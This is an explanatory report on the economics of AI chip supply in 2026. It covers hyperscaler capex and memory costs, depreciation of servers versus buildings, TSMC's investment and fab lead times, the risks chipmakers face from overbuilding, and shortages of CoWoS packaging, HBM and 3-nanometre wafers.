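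Patel's estimate was probably a little low by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis had assumed that DRAM prices would more than double in 2026, and TrendForce now expects server DRAM to end the year at 3.7 times its starting price. But total spending hasn't risen enough to fit the highest estimates easily. The four companies' guidance rose by about $90 billion between January and October. Suppose memory took about $190 billion, or 30%, of the January total, and every extra dollar went on memory. Memory's share would then be 39%. It could be higher only if the companies had cut their other purchases to pay for memory, so a share of 30–40% seems most likely.

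### Why chips make up more of the annual cost

A building lasts much longer than the servers inside it. Alphabet assumes in its accounts that servers and networking equipment generally last six years, while assets in its data-centre category last between seven and 40. It spreads the cost of each asset over its life, which is called depreciation. Out of every $100 that Alphabet invests, the $65 for servers and networking adds about $10.80 a year in depreciation. If the data-centre assets last 20 years on average, the other $35 adds only $1.75 a year. Servers and networking then make up 86% of annual depreciation, compared with 65% of the initial investment.

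Money tied up in equipment also has a cost, because the company must pay lenders or give up other investments. Economists include this with a capital recovery factor, which converts an initial cost into equal annual payments:

Annual cost = initial cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here *r* is the annual cost of capital and *n* is the life of the asset in years. At a cost of capital of 10%, something that costs $100 works out at $23 a year if it lasts six years and about $12 a year if it lasts 20. In its model of a one-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings and other facilities. Applied to the $30 billion of IT hardware and $14 billion of other costs in a typical gigawatt, they give:

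IT hardware: $30 billion × 0.24 = $7.2 billion a year

Everything else: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion a year

Computing equipment's share rises from 68% of the initial cost to 80% of the annual capital cost. (Epoch AI's own model uses cheaper inputs and arrives at $8.5 billion a year in total, including running costs.)

Electricity adds little to the cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and IT equipment running at 71% of capacity on average, which comes to about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. Foxconn's estimate for a Rubin data centre is higher, at $1.3 billion a year, but it also estimates that hardware depreciation is about six times as much. A company short of electricity can therefore afford to pay far more than the usual price if doing so gets its chips running sooner.

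The useful life of chips is the most disputed number in these calculations. If IT equipment lasts only three years, the annual cost in Epoch AI's model rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion. If it lasts seven, the cost falls to about $7 billion. According to Patel, the investor Michael Burry argues for three years or less because much better chips appear so often that old ones quickly lose their value. Patel thinks this would be true if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted. While new chips are scarce, he argues, an old chip is worth whatever its owner can earn by running AI models on it, and better models have increased that amount. His argument is convincing while the shortage lasts, but a sudden increase in supply would make Burry's assumption more realistic.

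Asset lives also affect what companies should build first. On the figures above, leaving a gigawatt of servers in a warehouse costs about $600 million a month, while leaving a data centre empty costs about $150 million. A hyperscaler that cannot time both perfectly is therefore better off finishing the building before the chips arrive.

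## How much are chipmakers investing in new factories, and why not more?

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025, and in October it had nearly 20 plants under construction. It still cannot make as many chips as its customers want. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, so supply in 2026 depends mostly on decisions made several years ago. Chipmakers also have reason to be cautious, because a factory's owner has to keep paying for it if orders dry up, while most of the profit from an extra AI chip goes to other companies.

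### How much TSMC spends

In January 2026, TSMC announced capex of $52–56 billion for the year (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). On its April call, it said it would spend towards the top of that range (TSMC, 2026). It raised the plan to $60–64 billion in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and left it there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

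About 70–80% of the money, or $42–51 billion, goes to advanced manufacturing processes. About 10% goes to specialty processes, such as those for camera sensors and car chips. The remaining 10–20% pays for advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

Capex has more than doubled since 2024, but so far it has only kept pace with sales. The 2026 revenue figure below is TSMC's 2025 revenue plus 44%, the growth the company forecast in October.

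| Year | Revenue, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90 | 29.8 | 33% |
| 2025 | 122 | 40.9 | 34% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 176 | 60–64 | 34–36% |

TSMC could afford to invest more. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October call, and its operating profit was 58.7% of revenue in the third quarter. It has not said how much it will invest in 2027. According to the same article, analysts forecast $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs expecting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

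Some of the increase pays for higher prices. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the July increase to stronger demand and higher tool prices. Newer processes also need more equipment for the same output. In January, TSMC said that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nanometres than at 3 nanometres. A 50% rise in capex therefore increases the amount of new capacity by less than 50%.

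TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* ("TSMC sees 'no sign at all' of slowing chip demand, rebutting AI investment worries"). That total includes old processes that TSMC is barely expanding. Leading-edge capacity is growing much faster, and TSMC expects annual capacity for its 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027.

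### Spending by memory makers and the rest of the industry

Memory makers were planning much smaller increases in investment before most of the rise in memory prices. In November 2025, TrendForce expected SK Hynix to invest $20.5 billion in DRAM in 2026 (up 17% from 2025), Samsung $20 billion (up 11%) and Micron $13.5 billion (up 23%).

More recent forecasts of equipment sales suggest that they are now spending faster. SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, forecast in July 2026 that equipment sales would rise 23.2% in 2026 to $165.9 billion, as Hess (2026), in *Global semiconductor equipment sales set to hit record US$165.9B in 2026*, reported. Li (2026), in *SEMI上修2026全球半導體設備展望，銷售額度創新高* ("SEMI raises its 2026 chip equipment outlook to a record"), gives the breakdown, in billions of dollars:

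| Equipment for | 2026 sales | Growth in 2026 | 2028 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips, including those TSMC makes for others | 78.0 | 18.9% | 104.7 |
| DRAM | 38.8 | 39% | 56.9 |
| NAND flash | 13.9 | 30.7% | 20.8 |
| Testing | 15.3 | 31% | 20.8 |
| Assembly and packaging | 6.7 | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| Total, including other equipment | 165.9 | 23.2% | 229.5 |

Sales of DRAM equipment are growing faster than those of other chipmaking equipment in 2026, but much more slowly than memory revenue, which WSTS expects to rise by 345%. Sales of DRAM and NAND equipment equalled about 17% of memory revenue in 2025. On SEMI's July forecast, they will equal about 5% in 2026. Memory makers have so far spent little of their extra revenue on new machines, and they can't install many more until they have built the factories to hold them.

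By December SEMI had raised its forecast again. It expected equipment sales to grow 35%, from $134.7 billion in 2025 to $182 billion in 2026, and to reach $240 billion in 2027, according to Chung's (2026) *半導體設備銷售明年估2400億美元 SEMI：2028年上看2790億美元* ("Chip equipment sales put at $240 billion next year, with SEMI seeing $279 billion in 2028"). SEMI (2026) forecast $279 billion for 2028, 22% more than it had forecast in July.

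A narrower SEMI forecast from October covers only equipment for making chips on standard 300-millimetre wafers. It projects that spending will rise 31% to $149 billion in 2026 and reach $227 billion by 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). That implies growth of about 15% a year after 2026. Both forecasts show growth slowing within two years. Earlier forecasts of chip sales and hyperscaler capex did too, and analysts later had to raise them.

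### From the decision to the chips

To build a factory, a chipmaker first secures a site, permits, electricity and water. Builders put up the shell and then fit out the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tight control of temperature and vibration, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The chipmaker has to order its tools during construction because equipment makers need time to build them. Technicians then install and calibrate the machines, and engineers run trial wafers until the process works reliably.

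TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and planned to move in the tools during the year. It was still installing them in October. It expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months after the building was ready.

A fab's output keeps growing after volume production begins. During this period, called the ramp, the fab installs more tools and improves its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a fab starts with 5,000 wafers a month, each holding 60 large AI dies, and a 50% yield. It produces 150,000 working dies a month. At 20,000 wafers a month and an 80% yield, it would produce 960,000, more than six times as many. Wei says the ramp takes one to two years, on top of the two to three years needed to build the fab.

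In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Liu in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That is only 14 to 20 months after the announcement, but TSMC already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan and had probably done some of the preparation before it made the plan public. If a wafer leaves the fab in late June 2028, the finished chip would be sold in early September and first used in a data centre between December 2028 and March 2029, based on Epoch AI's figures for typical delays. By Wei's estimate of how long the ramp takes, the fab would reach full output in 2029 or 2030.

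Developing the manufacturing process takes even longer. TSMC said in July that it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, the successor to its 2-nanometre family, then build the capacity and ramp it up. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, so it must have begun that work before the AI boom.

Because of these delays, the record budget does little for AI developers in the short run. Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC was investing for 2028 and 2029. Until then, it has to get more from its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, shifting production between processes and closing two older fabs to free up space. Wei said using AI in the fabs had raised productivity by 1% or 2%. Such gains are cheap and quick, but too small to close a large shortage.

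### Which plants are coming, and how big is the gap?

Of the nearly 20 plants under construction, 13 are in Taiwan and five or six are overseas. They include packaging plants as well as fabs. TSMC gave dates for four that will make 3-nanometre chips:

| Plant | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| First new fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
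| Second new fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

Adding so much 3-nanometre capacity is a change of policy for TSMC, which normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned capacity and invests in the next one. In July it also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for at least four more plants and said the pace would depend on the market. Because it has no fixed schedule, the $100 billion is a weaker commitment than the annual capex budget.

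In January, Wei hoped that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. On the July call, an analyst suggested that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei gave no number but called it "a very big gap". *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* ("TSMC posts record quarterly profit and speeds up global expansion on strong AI demand"; Zheng, 2026) reported that in October Wei could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink, because customers were still raising their requests while TSMC expanded. Park adds that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and that chipmaking tools are also scarce.

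As with memory, customers' requests are an unreliable measure of the gap, because a shortage encourages buyers to ask for more than they need.

### Why a chipmaker might build too little

Memory makers have twice lost heavily in the past decade after expanding in good times. In 2018 cloud companies had bought more memory than they needed, and they cut their orders while they used up their stocks. The second bust came after the pandemic, when people stopped buying so many computers and phones. WSTS's figures and the companies' own accounts show how quickly the money disappeared:

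| | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World memory sales, $ billion | 158 | 106 | 130 | 92 |
| SK Hynix operating profit, trillion won | 20.8 | 2.7 | 6.8 | −7.7 |
| Micron revenue, $ billion (financial year to about August) | 30.4 | 23.4 | 30.8 | 15.5 |

Memory prices fall sharply in a bust because makers have already paid for their fabs and earn more by running them and selling at low prices than by leaving them idle. The surplus lasts until demand recovers or makers accept lower revenue and cut production. They also cut investment. Micron reduced its capex from $12 billion in its 2022 financial year to $7 billion in 2023, and SK Hynix said it would cut its investment by more than half. The last bust helped cause the current shortage because fabs have a lead time of two to three years, so one postponed in 2023 would have opened in about 2025 or 2026, when AI demand was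 growing faster than the supply of memory.

TSMC makes chips to order, so it doesn't face the same collapse in market prices, but it does risk having empty fabs. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and TSMC writes that off over five years, roughly the period over which it depreciates its tools. At full capacity the fab brings in $10 billion a year and spends $2 billion on materials, power and other running costs. If running costs rise and fall with output, then each year:

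Profit at full capacity = 10 − 2 − 4 = $4 billion

Profit at half capacity = 5 − 1 − 4 = 0

Profit when idle = 0 − 0 − 4 = −$4 billion

TSMC gains $4 billion if the orders come and loses $4 billion if they don't. It should build only if it thinks the chance of filling the fab is better than 50%. (The example leaves out partial use and the cost of tying up money.)

Suppose the chips from a full fab also earn their designers and the cloud companies $16 billion a year. Together, the companies in the chain would gain $20 billion if the orders come and still lose only $4 billion if they don't, so the fab is worth building for them as a group if the chance of filling it is above one in six, or about 17%. If the chance is between 17% and 50%, TSMC would be right to refuse to build a fab that its customers have good reason to want.

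The real difference is probably larger. In Bernstein's cost breakdown, Nvidia's gross profit on its GPUs is at least eight times what the chip factories receive. TSMC bears the risk that a fab will sit idle, but receives only a small share of the revenue from the chips.

### Is TSMC's caution holding AI back?

Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter *Stratechery* and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argue that TSMC's caution limits AI. TSMC bears the cost of building too much, but most of the cost of building too little falls on companies that could have sold more AI services. TSMC can even benefit from a shortage, because its fabs stay full. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that high utilisation, partly the result of disciplined capacity planning, was supporting its profits.

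TSMC's past spending fits this argument. Its capex for 2023 to 2025 totaled $101 billion, which implies about $30 billion for 2023, slightly more than it spent in 2024. So TSMC didn't increase its investment during the first two years of the AI boom, the years that mattered most for supply in 2026. It has also underestimated its own sales. In January 2026 it expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year, but by October it expected 44%.

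TSMC had less reason to expand at the time than it seems now. Its revenue fell by about 9% in 2023 as demand for phones and computers weakened, and nobody knew how long AI developers could keep multiplying their spending. More capacity for logic chips would also have produced few extra AI chips whenever memory or packaging limited production.

In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless investment would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances. He also looked into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems. When he asked the cloud companies about electricity, they said they had begun planning their power supply five or six years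 earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

TSMC makes its own estimate of demand, which is lower than the total its customers request. In July Wei said he believed that every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Each customer's chief executive has an ambitious plan, and several of those plans may depend on winning the same business. TSMC also checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States, and it said the results were good.

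These checks can show whether a building will be ready for next year's chips, but not whether AI services will earn enough in 2030 to keep a new fab busy. On that question, TSMC relies on much the same optimism as its customers. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but admits it may dip before then. When TSMC reported its results in October, Asian chip shares were falling on fears about interest rates and the funding of AI, according to Park. TSMC said it had seen no sign of weaker demand.

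TSMC says it cannot meet even its own discounted estimate of demand. If so, earlier decisions and construction time are now the main limits on output in 2026 and 2027, rather than caution about today's orders. Thompson and Patel's criticism applies more to the fabs TSMC is deciding on now, for 2029 and later, and the evidence on those is mixed. TSMC is spending a record amount and says capex will be much higher in the next three years than in the last three, but in 2026 it is still investing only about a third of its revenue.

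### Who else could carry the risk?

Customers who want more fabs can take on some of the risk, for example by promising to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. In the example above, a customer who guaranteed payment for half of the fab's output would pay TSMC $5 billion a year, enough to cover the $4 billion write-off even if the fab stood idle. As long as the customer paid, TSMC would not lose money, so it would have a reason to build even if the fab were much less likely to be needed. But a start-up that depends on new investment may be least able to pay in a downturn, which is when TSMC would need the money.

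Advance payments protect the chipmaker better because it already holds the cash. Nvidia's deposits and non-cancellable orders provide some of this protection. Long-term contracts for memory chips can too, if they oblige the buyer to keep buying when prices fall. A contract that only caps the price protects the buyer and leaves the memory maker with the risk of a bust.

Some customers have offered to finance production lines at SK Hynix. Such a deal would spare the company much of the cost of idle equipment. In exchange, the customer would presumably want first claim on the memory, which SK Hynix could otherwise sell to the highest bidder. While prices are rising, a profitable memory maker may not want to give up that option. Customer financing also doesn't remove the delays in building cleanrooms and getting tools.

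Some of TSMC's customers invest in the companies that use their chips, but TSMC has avoided doing so. When an analyst asked in July whether it would, Wei said no. If TSMC owned stakes in AI developers, a fall in AI demand would hurt it through both empty fabs and losses on its investments.

Governments also share the cost. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona in 2024, only about 2.5% of the $265 billion it now plans to invest there. The US tax credit for chip factories could be worth far more. A 2025 law raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. If the credit covered the whole $20 billion fab in the example, TSMC's annual write-off would fall from $4 billion to $2.6 billion, and it would need only a one-in-three chance of filling the fab. But building and running a fab costs more in the United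 States than in Taiwan, so part of the subsidy only offsets the higher costs. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years.

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are pursuing their own chip factory project, called Terafab. When an analyst raised it in April, Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts" and repeated his figures for how long it takes to build a fab and ramp up production. A newcomer also has to learn a process that TSMC has refined over decades. If Terafab began building its first fab in December 2026 and matched TSMC's pace, it would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

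By October, TSMC was in talks about working with Terafab in Texas and had sent a team to assess the state as a site for its own expansion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei said various forms of cooperation were possible, but TSMC would have to run any plant. If Musk's companies paid for a fab and TSMC operated it, the customer would carry most of the financial risk and TSMC would supply expertise that Musk's companies could not quickly buy. The companies had not agreed on who would own the plant or how much it would produce.

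## Which parts of an AI chip have been in shortest supply?

Advanced packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) replaced it during 2025. Both were still scarce in late 2026, as were the 3-nanometre wafers that the newest AI chips need. The most detailed estimates, from Epoch AI, end in 2025 and measure how much of each part AI chips use, which is not quite the same as a shortage.

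### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

Suppliers don't publish how much of their output goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates it from the chips sold by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It infers how many of each type were sold each quarter, largely from revenue. Because parts are used eight to ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, it counts two-thirds of the HBM in one quarter's chips towards the previous quarter.

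Epoch AI next adds chips and parts that the designers had paid for but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates how much of that was for AI chips and divides the amount by the cost of making each chip. It also adds back chips that US export controls left without a buyer, including 600,000–700,000 of Nvidia's H20s.

Three formulas convert the number of chips into parts:

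Logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield, the share of packages that work, appears in all three because a failed package wastes the logic and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95–99% for a mature form of CoWoS. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's yields were above 98% by May 2026.

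Take the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025. Each carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, so at a 97% yield:

Memory used = 700,000 × 141 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 102 million gigabytes

At an illustrative price of $15 a gigabyte, that memory would have cost about $1.5 billion. Chips sitting in a warehouse therefore held memory equal to 4% of the year's HBM supply.

Epoch AI then calculates the amount used as a share of estimated world supply. For logic, it starts from TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre wafers, which was $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. If TSMC has 90% of the market, the world total is about 445,000. For HBM, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share, then checks the result against Micron's whole-market figures of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. For packaging, it takes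 analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

Other analysts' estimates are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated Nvidia's 2024 use of CoWoS at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of 2025 HBM spending at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. Analysts may rely on some of the same industry reports, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* advises trusting the annual figures more than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on assumptions about delays and inventory.

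### From packaging to memory

The table shows the four designers' estimated share of world supply.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened, partly because new chips carried much more of it. The four AI chip designers' share of leading-edge logic stayed low, at 10–12% in 2025 according to Epoch AI's estimates. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four combined.

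Chinese companies were large buyers of HBM until new US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and they stocked up beforehand. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China that month, worth about $1.4 billion according to Epoch AI.

The loss of these buyers explains most of the sudden rise in the four designers' share in early 2025. In the last quarter of 2024, the four used about $4.9 billion of HBM and everyone else used $2.65 billion. In the next quarter, everyone else used only $0.94 billion. That drop alone would have raised the four's share from 64% to 84%. The controls therefore left more HBM for American designers at first, but their demand then used it up. By the end of 2025, they were using nearly $11 billion of HBM a quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

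### Does a high share prove a shortage?

AI chips' 97% share of HBM is not evidence of a shortage, because almost nobody except makers of AI chips buys HBM, and the share would be just as high in a glut. Epoch AI's estimate of HBM supply is also based on sales, not on what the factories could have made, so it can't show whether they had spare capacity.

The packaging figure is better evidence because Epoch AI compares use with capacity. If the capacity reports are right, a share near 100% means production lines were full. But the overall figure can hide differences between products. In mid-2025, stocks built up for CoWoS-S, the older type, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, remained in short supply. Packaging could therefore still have limited Nvidia's chip output after the overall figure had fallen to 84%.

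Stockpiling also affects the HBM figure. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia added about $1 billion of HBM to its stocks in the fourth quarter of 2025, equal to 9% of that quarter's supply. Without that stockpiling, the four designers' share would have been about 88%. HBM may still have been scarce, because companies tend to stockpile what they fear they won't be able to get.

Evidence from suppliers also indicates that memory factories had no spare capacity. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025, and customers offered to pay for new production lines. Memory prices then rose several-fold.

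Factories that make logic chips can be full even when AI accounts for a small share of their production. VectorShift's summary of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call describes very tight capacity in both wafer production and advanced packaging. Epoch AI still calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could outbid phone makers for manufacturing capacity.

Google's experience suggests that outbidding other customers for wafers was not so easy. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more wafers after demand for its AI products jumped in late 2025, but TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Patel said TSMC was not raising its prices, so a late customer could not get more wafers by paying more. TSMC favoured customers that had committed early, as Nvidia had, and preferred to supply general-purpose processors because it considered that business more stable.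 A shortage of logic chips could therefore hold back one designer even while memory limited the industry as a whole.

### Why HBM leaves less memory for phones

A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Each die in an HBM stack needs space for vertical connections and for the circuits that move data through them, which leaves less room for memory cells. Stacking also causes losses, because one bad die can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 dies has a 99% chance of surviving the process, only 89% of stacks will work.

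Even at the lower ratio, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia Rubin use as much wafer area as 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which is enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Chip designers can't easily avoid this by using ordinary DRAM. Memory connects along the edge of a processor, where space is limited. One stack of Rubin's HBM4 has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

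2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second

Patel estimates that ordinary DRAM could deliver at most 128 billion bytes a second through the same length of edge, about a twentieth as much. The processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

The shortage reaches phones and personal computers because memory makers can use the same wafers to make memory for these devices or for AI chips. In early 2026 Patel estimated that the cost of the DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Makers of cheap phones are hit harder because memory is a larger part of their costs and their margins are thinner. Patel's firm forecast that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027.

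That forecast may be too gloomy, though there are signs of the effect. In October 2026, TSMC said that higher component prices were hurting price-sensitive consumer markets, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. Its revenue from phone chips still rose 10% from the previous quarter, but its most advanced chips go mainly into expensive phones, so we can't infer much about cheap phones from that increase.

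High prices for ordinary DRAM can also draw wafers away from HBM. If HBM takes three times the wafer area per gigabyte, it must sell for at least three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue from a wafer, before counting the cost of stacking. TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027 works out at $24–44 a gigabyte, so ordinary DRAM would earn as much per wafer at $8–15 a gigabyte. Patel was already using a figure of $12 a gigabyte for phone memory in early 2026.

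SK Hynix's finance chief said in October that the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow significantly in 2027 because new contracts reflected the higher value of HBM4 (Park, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* ["SK Hynix: next year's HBM prices and volumes agreed, reflecting the value of HBM4"]). This implies that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. AI chip designers now have to pay enough to keep memory makers producing HBM.

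### Packaging in late 2026

Packaging capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its model has TSMC reaching 90,000–110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. TrendForce's figure is 120,000–140,000, according to Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relays market talk about 2027, and *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives the target for 2028.

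| Date | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (market talk) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 |

TSMC can expand packaging relatively quickly. In July, packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, far less time than a new fab takes to build. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to 10% by the end of the year.

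The number of finished chips will grow more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting bigger. The largest die that chipmaking tools can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC already makes packages with five times that area and is developing ones with 14 times that area. Based on area alone, a CoWoS wafer has room for at most 16 of the current packages or five of the larger ones.

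Packaging was still short in the second half of the year. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. TSMC was also reportedly considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices, which is further evidence of strong demand (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). TSMC saw competition from other packaging companies, such as Intel, as a benefit because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) ("Transcript of TSMC's Q2 2026 earnings call"). Competition would only have that effect if some customers could have used more wafers but had no way to package them.

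### HBM4 and the promises of sold-out memory

At the end of October, SK Hynix said it had "effectively sold out" of DRAM and HBM through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* ("Demand is twice supply: the SK Hynix earnings call"), reports that the company had signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It was still negotiating the rest of the "sold out" volume. The signed contracts include deposits, so customers would lose money by backing out, but they can still drop unsigned requests.

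SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit and expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and was still getting requests for more, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]* ("Samsung: next year's HBM sold out, ten more long-term memory contracts in negotiation"). Samsung expects tight supply in 2028 too. The next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies and need more wiring steps, so a given fab will make fewer of them.

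Some customers now plan to use memory stacks with eight layers instead of 12. SK Hynix said they were doing this to get more AI chips out of a limited supply. If the dies are the same, 120 million of them fill 10 million 12-layer stacks or 15 million eight-layer ones, so designers can build up to 50% more chips, each with a third less memory. Denser dies in HBM4E will make up for much of the lost capacity.

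Cortex Advisory argues that the bottleneck is now Nvidia's certification of HBM for use in its chips, rather than how much HBM suppliers can make. Nvidia approved HBM4 from three suppliers in June. Early estimates gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders for Rubin and Samsung 20–30%. The brokerage Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK Hynix in total HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]* ("SK Hynix: DRAM and HBM sold out to 2029, with requests for contracts beyond five years").

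But certification limits the total number of AI chips only if a rejected supplier has HBM that nobody else will buy. All three suppliers are approved and the two largest are sold out for 2027, so changing Nvidia's allocation would mostly move orders from one company to another. Total supply depends on factories and yields. SK Hynix planned to bring its new M15X fab to full capacity by the end of 2026, and its HBM4 yields were better than expected.

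### The move to 3 nanometres

Nvidia's Blackwell chips use TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. Its Rubin chips use 3 nanometres, as do Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3, so AI designers are now competing for wafers that used to go mainly to Apple. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers were in short supply in September. Amazon had recently secured more 3-nanometre capacity, but Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced output.

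TSMC's 3-nanometre output has grown quickly. The process accounted for 28% of its wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, as Zheng reported, while total revenue rose by about 38%. Applying those increases to Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 wafers a quarter gives roughly 650,000. The true number is lower if TSMC's average price per wafer has risen.

According to figures discussed in Patel's interview, Nvidia would have more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. If so, AI chip designers will no longer have much room to outbid other customers. A group that uses 10% of the wafers can double its supply if everyone else gives up a ninth of theirs, but a group that uses 70% would gain only 43% even if it took every remaining wafer. Apple's move to 2 nanometres frees some capacity, but after that, growth has to come from new fabs and converted tools.

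Samsung offers only limited relief, because it expects demand for its own processes at 8 nanometres and below to exceed capacity in 2027. The shortage has also spread to less advanced suppliers. Makers of older types of chip and independent packaging companies were raising prices in July, according to *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026).

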